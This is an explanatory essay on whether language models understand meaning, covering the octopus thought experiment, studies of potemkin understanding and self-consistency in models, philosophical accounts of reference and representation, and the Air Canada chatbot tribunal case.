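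"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts B off and replies in B's place. The octopus can keep up small talk. But then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

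This has not held up well as a prediction about language models, which now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is harder to refute. They held that when the octopus's replies make sense, A is supplying the meaning herself, just as people waiting for a lift supply the meaning of the lit "5".

Numbers are an unusually good case for learning from text. A description of a bear is very different from a bear, but a page of correct sums has much of the structure of arithmetic, and the one-digit adder showed how far such structure limits what a digit can stand for. Text also contains quantities, such as five words in a sentence or five asterisks in a row, so a model can have things to count in its input, much as Hauser's calculator had key presses. It may still count them badly. Leading models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", partly because they receive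 text in chunks of several letters.

### Potemkin understanding

More recent critics have tested whether a model's answers about a concept are consistent with each other. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from exams, in which an examiner asks a few questions and infers that a student understands a concept. This inference is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

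To make this exact, they define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that a human being might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

For example, suppose a pupil could read the one-digit adder's figures only in the four ways that fit all its sums. Asking her what "1" stands for would show whether she uses the ordinary reading, because only that reading makes it one. Asking about "5" would not, because all four readings make it five. But if she might have matched the ten figures with the ten numbers in any order, a correct answer about "1" would still leave 362,880 possible readings.

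Mancoridis and colleagues argue that language models may, like the second pupil, misunderstand things in ways that no person would. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). They then had to judge, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce the rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

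Two further tests did not need a human grader. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. In the other, it wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers.

| Test | Published rate | Wrong or conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 55% | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 40% |
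| Editing examples | 40% | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 22% | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 62% | 31% |

The columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that a model that guessed would have a 100% error rate. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this for inflating the numbers. Doubling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but it is easy to misread. The post halves all the rates, including those for producing and editing examples, which had not been doubled.

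The post's better criticism is that the paper didn't compare the models with people. Mancoridis and colleagues call the ABAB failure "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but they didn't give the test to any people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and people use many concepts they couldn't define. If reciting the count had been the keystone, the girl who counted her crackers but couldn't give her father two would have been a human potemkin. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems fair.

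It is also hard to tell a misunderstanding from a slip. In one example, Claude wrote a question asking how two people were related if the grandfather of one's father was a brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when asked to grade it. Although Claude contradicted itself, many people who know what a cousin is would also get confused by this question.

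The models that reason at length before answering judged their own examples more consistently. OpenAI's o3-mini misjudged its own examples less than 2% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini disagreed with its own graded answers more often than GPT-4o did (33% against 23%), and the post's author couldn't explain why.

### Whether newer models still do it

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each puzzle, the models also had to write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible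 starting grid.

On 400 published puzzles, the three models named above produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time. But the five models passed all five extra tasks on 21% to 58% of those puzzles, depending on the model, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Giving it all five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one typical task five times did so in 20.2%. So repeating one kind of question would have exposed most of the failures. Without the task of making a new pair, the difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%). At least on these puzzles, GPT-5.4 seems to have a real but unreliable skill.

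Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program for a published puzzle but got another task wrong, its wrong answer contradicted the program about four times in five. A high rate is expected, because an answer that agreed with a correct program would normally be right.

Newer models therefore still give the kind of mixed answers that Mancoridis and colleagues described. It isn't clear how much worse they are than people, because Beger and colleagues ran no formal study with human solvers and mostly used settings that limit how long a model reasons.

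*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, reports that models also fail to organise concepts into consistent hierarchies, even when given the hierarchy explicitly. At least part of this evidence dates back to a 2021 paper by Ian Porada and colleagues, the source of the method for supplying the hierarchy. In that paper, a model rated it plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does.

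Consistency would not prove understanding either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, twelve kinds of test in which a model had to produce something and then check it. In one, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. Consistency varied widely between models. The more consistent models also repeated more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for their medical exam scores.

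That result comes from only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it, and the pattern weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the twelve tests, which measured whether a model would approve its own answer when the reasoning for it was incomplete. Still, it isn't surprising that a model can be consistent and wrong, since the calculator with crossed wires shows "5" for 1 + 1 every time.

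### Borrowing words from a community

Failures such as misjudging a haiku can't show that a model's words have no meaning, because the model is wrong about haikus only if its word "haiku" means haiku. A person can also be badly wrong about something and still be talking about it.

Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Philosophers call the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker *externalism*. Similarly, people today can refer to Napoleon because a long chain of speakers connects them to him. Chen and colleagues describe how some philosophers extend this to language models. The people who wrote the training text were connected to Napoleon and to strawberries, and the text connects the model to those people. On this view, the model's "Churchill"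 can refer to Churchill, even though the ant's track could not depict him.

Critics reply that people keep such a chain going by intending to use a name as others do, and that a model has no intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers developed their theories of reference by thinking about people, so the theories include details that may matter only for people, and that a theory covering machines should be more abstract. One could then say that training a model to use a word as its sources do serves the same purpose as a person's intention to use the word as other speakers do.

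If this is right, Bender and Koller's argument fails as an argument about words, because a word can acquire its meaning from a community without each user learning it from the world. But reference requires little understanding. Putnam could refer to elms while knowing hardly anything about them. A printed encyclopedia also refers to Napoleon, and the "5" on the panel stands for five because of what engineers and passengers do.

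Cappelen and Dever make the much stronger claim in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT has understanding, beliefs and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that something that answers a question normally understands it and knows the answer, and that something that knows has beliefs. They reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of how a system works doesn't rule out a description in terms of what it knows.

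That last point is sound, but the argument resembles Hauser's, which is that calculating is thinking and his calculator therefore thinks. Searle would say that ChatGPT doesn't *really* answer questions, and Cappelen and Dever would ask him what is missing. The more a model's conversation resembles a person's, the more Searle needs to answer them. With the pocket calculator, he could at least point to everything else it couldn't do.

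### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give a model's internal states something to represent, without relying on what the words mean to people. Training repeatedly changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. If an internal state survives because it helps in a certain way, helping in that way becomes its function, and it can then fail at that function, as edge-detecting cells in the brain can. Beckmann and Queloz use this argument to explain how a model could apply its concepts correctly or incorrectly.

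The answer then depends on what training rewards. At first a model is trained only to predict the next word, and a prediction counts as right if it matches the text, even if the text is false. If nearly every text said that 7 + 5 is 13, training would favour 13. In a later stage, training favours the answers that human raters prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, an internal state may survive because it helped the model get something right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this later stage especially important. They also deny that a model needs a camera or a body to represent the world, or that either would be enough.

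When the packing machine read order slips, customers cared about the number of eggs in the box. But a person rating a model's answers may reward whatever *looks* right, and a program that checks the model's sums compares figures only with other figures, not with eggs. A sceptic can therefore say that the state's function concerns text that pleases a rater or passes a program's check. This is the disjunction problem again, with the word "five" and the number five as the rival meanings.

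The sceptic might add that any meaning the states acquire is still borrowed, since a company decided what to reward. This objection fits Searle's view better than Dretske's, because Dretske made an exception for artefacts that learn, and a language model, unlike the display, has learned a great deal.

### Three grades of understanding

The arguments so far concern whether a model's states and words are about anything. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, so they ask how well those states are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding, each building on the one before.

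*Conceptual understanding* requires an internal state that connects the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to descriptions in several languages and reaches its strongest activity only for that bridge. Other researchers found a pattern for eyes that also responds to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw an eye. A comparable state for five would respond to "5", "five", "cinq" and five dots. The vision model that could compare large quantities but not name them lacked part of such a state for those quantities.

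*State-of-the-world understanding* requires links between such states that record particular facts and are updated when those facts change, as when someone takes an egg from a box of five. The best-known evidence comes from a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues decoded the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Chen and colleagues mention a less encouraging case, in which a model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

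*Principled understanding* requires a compact rule that connects many facts, rather than a list of them. The network that learned to add on circles is a clear example, though tiny and unable to do anything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method for adding two-digit numbers is harder to judge. It works for sums the model hasn't memorised, but it connects far fewer sums than column addition does.

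The grades apply to what a model does on a particular task, so a single model can use a rule for one question and a crude shortcut for the next. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new panel reads the notes left on the table. Some jurors are experts, and others just count how often a name comes up. The jury has to return one verdict, even though no juror understood the whole case.

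People who can explain something can usually apply it. In a language model, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the application. This would explain why a model can define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme, but Mancoridis and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so nobody has shown that this happened in their cases. Queloz and Beckmann propose crediting a model with understanding when it has a sound mechanism for the task, the task reliably activates that mechanism, and the mechanism determines the output. On that view, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the sound mechanism is absent, since a worse one may have overridden it.

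### Only correlation

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still say that researchers have found only correlations. A network that predicts text about the Golden Gate Bridge has to track something that varies with whether the text is about the bridge, so finding such a pattern is unsurprising and doesn't show that the pattern is *about* the bridge. Sceptics add that once we know how the network turns numbers into other numbers, we explain nothing more by saying that it understands.

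Steering experiments answer part of this by showing that the pattern affects what the model writes, but they don't show that the pattern stands for the bridge rather than for a certain kind of text. Showing that requires an argument like Coelho Mollo and Millière's or the externalists', and a better experiment won't persuade a sceptic who rejects both.

The claim that a known mechanism leaves nothing to explain is weaker. Neurons have a mechanism too, and nobody thinks that fully explaining it would show that people understand nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) grants that there are good reasons to doubt whether models really understand, but argues that many of the strongest objections to using words like "understand" for machines rest on misconceptions about both human cognition and AI.

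None of this evidence bears directly on whether language models are conscious. A model's own reports are little help, because it learned from text by people who describe their experiences and could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences itself. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had done something else. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. They also suggest that experience may matter more for understanding some subjects than others. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can use the word correctly. But it would be odd to tell someone who could count, add and explain what she was doing that she didn't know what five is.

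### What people use the word for

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements. The other calculates it from the formula

d = ½gt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. In a test, the table gives the right answer 83% of the time and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. One scientist concludes that the table understands falling objects better, and another prefers the formula because it captures how distance depends on time.

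The table is the better tool for the times it lists, but only the formula gives an answer for other times. Saying that a system understands something is partly a prediction about how it will handle new cases like these, and its score on old cases can be a poor basis for that prediction.

GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid for one ARC puzzle but, according to Beger and colleagues, then failed all five of the other tasks for the same puzzle. An observer who saw only the correct grid might reasonably have inferred that the model had grasped the rule, and so predicted more success on the other tasks than it had.

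Bender and Koller underestimated what a model could learn from text alone. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got poor continuations. They suggested that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. The same year, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few solved examples. One may still deny that GPT-3 knew what the numbers were, but it would have been wrong to predict from this that the model couldn't add.

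People also have to decide how far to rely on a particular answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. Even if the model scored 95% on a medical test, she can't tell from that score whether this answer is among the 5% it gets wrong. She could look at how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wants to find out. So she needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how diseases work or only on which words tend to occur together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to draw this distinction without the word "understanding" ends up using the same concept with a different word.

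They are probably right about the idea, but the doctor can't inspect the model's mechanisms, and even specialists can trace only some of them. She can instead change a detail that should affect the diagnosis and see whether it does, then change one that shouldn't. She also needs to know which system she is testing. A model may be completely reliable at arithmetic only when it can send long sums to a calculator. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the system before asking what it understands, since the answer can differ for the model alone, the model with its tools, and the model with its user.

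The kind of understanding that matters also depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for a tool, while people may want more from a therapist. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex by talking with her. It has never met a second woman called Alex, who is so similar that talking with her instead would have left the program in exactly the same state. Many people would say that the program understands only the first Alex. But its advice might suit both women equally well, so someone who cared only about the advice would have no reason to make that distinction.

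A nurse who understood that a dose was dangerous is more to blame for giving it than one who had no way of knowing. But responsibility for what a machine says can be settled without deciding what the machine understood. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had bought plane tickets after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether or not the chatbot understood the fare rules.
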